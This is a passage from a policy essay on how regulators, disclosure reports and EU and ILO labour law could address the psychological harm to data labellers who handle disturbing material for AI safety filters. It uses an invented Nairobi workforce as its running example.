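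Developers could comply only on paper, for example by offering counselling that workers are afraid to use. Inspectors would need to interview labellers away from their managers. A developer could also buy a dataset that someone else had labelled, and truthfully report that it had employed no labellers. To prevent this, the rules would have to apply to the data regardless of who collected it. They should also cover all labelling of disturbing material. If they covered only safety work, developers could comply by doing less safety work or by calling it something else.

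### Publishing a separate account

Here the regulator decides on the safety case alone, and the developer describes process harm in a separate report. The report has no automatic consequences, however large the harm is. The labellers depend on customers, investors, unions and journalists to read it and act on it. A hospital choosing between two equally safe chatbots might well do so, but a person using a free chatbot probably won't.

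Current disclosure is poor. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of the documentation for AI models that write code, found no evidence on labour-related topics for 58–85% of models, depending on the topic. The auditors also followed the references in each model card, the document that describes a model and its limits, and found more information overall but little about labour. The documentation for HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, scored highest on working conditions. Some information also disappears over time. Links from the cards of two older Qwen models now lead to pages about newer ones. A useful account would therefore need a permanent copy for each model version.

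The essay *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* proposes that developers document labour risk as clearly as model risk. Model cards would state who handled the dangerous material, how their employer warned them, how many hours they were exposed, whether they could refuse items or switch to other work, and what care former workers receive. The essay adds that the point is "not to make AI less safe".

These details would reveal a lot about how a developer treats its labellers, but readers would need more figures to estimate the harm. For the invented chatbot, a fuller account might contain:

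| Topic | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Workforce | 1,000 labellers in Nairobi, all employed by one named contractor |
| Exposure | 600 passages a week for a year, 40% of them disturbing |
| Consent | Written warning with sample passages before hiring; labellers refused 2% of passages without losing pay |
| Pay | $270 a month, including a $70 bonus, beside an estimate of local living costs |
| Health | Clinicians diagnosed a mental illness in 14% of labellers and 4% of similar workers who did not read such material |
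| Care | Free treatment for three years after the contract; 60 of the 140 people diagnosed used it |
| Capability work | The same figures for people who labelled data for other purposes |
| Environment | Electricity, water and emissions for the filter and for the whole model |
| Alternatives | Less harmful methods that the developer considered, and why it rejected them |

Without the comparison group, readers might blame the labelling for all 140 illnesses instead of about 100. The health figures should include people who quit, since a developer could otherwise improve its results by surveying only those who stayed. If few people did the work, the developer would have to combine some figures to protect the workers' privacy.

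A developer could still game the account by relying on a contractor that tells it what it wants to hear. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) drew on a questionnaire and collaboration with data workers to document conditions that industry secrecy had hidden. A workers' association could check a developer's account in the same way, provided the developer released labellers from any secrecy agreement that stopped them from answering.

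### Leaving the matter to labour and environmental law

Labour inspectors and courts know far more about injuries at work than an AI regulator does. Labour law also applies whether someone reads violent text to train a filter or to make a model more capable, so it doesn't single out safety work. A carbon price similarly raises the cost of electricity whatever the computing is for. But these laws work only where they apply, and the labellers in the example are in Nairobi. Three recent international measures might help them:

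| Measure | Does it reach the labellers in Nairobi? | When does it take effect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU due diligence directive | Yes, if the developer is large enough | 26 July 2029 |
| ILO Convention 193 | Perhaps, if Kenya ratifies it | June 2027 at the earliest |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, covers people who get work through apps and websites. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, the law presumes they are employees. Workers hired through an intermediary must get the same protection. Platforms must also assess the risks that their automated systems pose to employees' mental health. This duty would cover a quota set by software, but not the content of the passages, which falls under older workplace safety law.

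Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This protects workers' privacy, but it also stops platforms from using software to track labellers' distress. The health figures in a separate account would have to come from another source, such as voluntary medical interviews.

Most EU countries are late in passing the laws the directive requires. On 1 December, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed them. Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four members had missed the deadline. Even full compliance would not help the labellers in Nairobi, because the directive covers only work performed in the EU. Compliance could also give platforms a reason to move labelling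 out of the EU.

Subcontracting can be a problem inside the EU too. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) call it a structural problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree this would help. A similar rule for labelling would put the employer's duties on the company that sets the quotas.

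The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), on corporate due diligence, does apply outside the EU. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and those of their business partners, and to address what they find. The partners' activities include "the development of the product or the service", which seems to cover labelling, and the directive counts harm to health as severe. An American developer is covered if its EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion for two years running. A European developer is covered if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, so one with 1,000 employees would normally be exempt however many labellers its contractors used.

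In February 2026 the European Union weakened the directive before it took effect. Companies now begin with a broad search for likely problems, using only reasonably available information. They may question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they can't reasonably get the information another way. Years of press reports about labelling in Kenya would make it hard for a developer to blame its contractors' secrecy for finding nothing.

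If a company can't stop an abuse, it may have to suspend the contract as a last resort. It must first consider whether suspension would do much more harm than the abuse, and if so it may continue the contract. This matters for labellers who would lose their jobs. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so a labeller would have to rely on national law. Countries must cap fines at 3% of worldwide turnover.

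The directive is less useful for emissions. It covers environmental damage only when someone breaches one of the prohibitions or obligations it lists, and lawful electricity use probably wouldn't breach any of them. The amendments also removed the duty to adopt a climate plan.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 193 in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The convention's text, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), covers online work, self-employed workers and subcontractors. Countries that ratify it must act to prevent occupational disease and must let workers leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their health in "imminent and serious danger".

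In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) interprets this as a right to stop viewing harmful content if there is no protection. He advised the workers' side in the negotiations, and a court might read the words more narrowly. A labeller whose depression develops over six months may find it hard to show that any one passage was an imminent danger.

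Each country applies the convention to platforms that operate, and people who work, in its own territory, so the labellers in Nairobi would depend mainly on Kenya ratifying it. Even then, a contractor that employs people in an office and assigns work through managers may not count as a platform. The American government voted against the convention, and the Indian and British governments abstained, according to the website Bot Populi. The convention comes into force a year after two countries ratify it. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a notice from the international union federation BWI.

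For now, the labellers in the example would have to rely mostly on Kenyan law. If they sued, the developer could move its next round of labelling to another country, as Meta did with its moderation.
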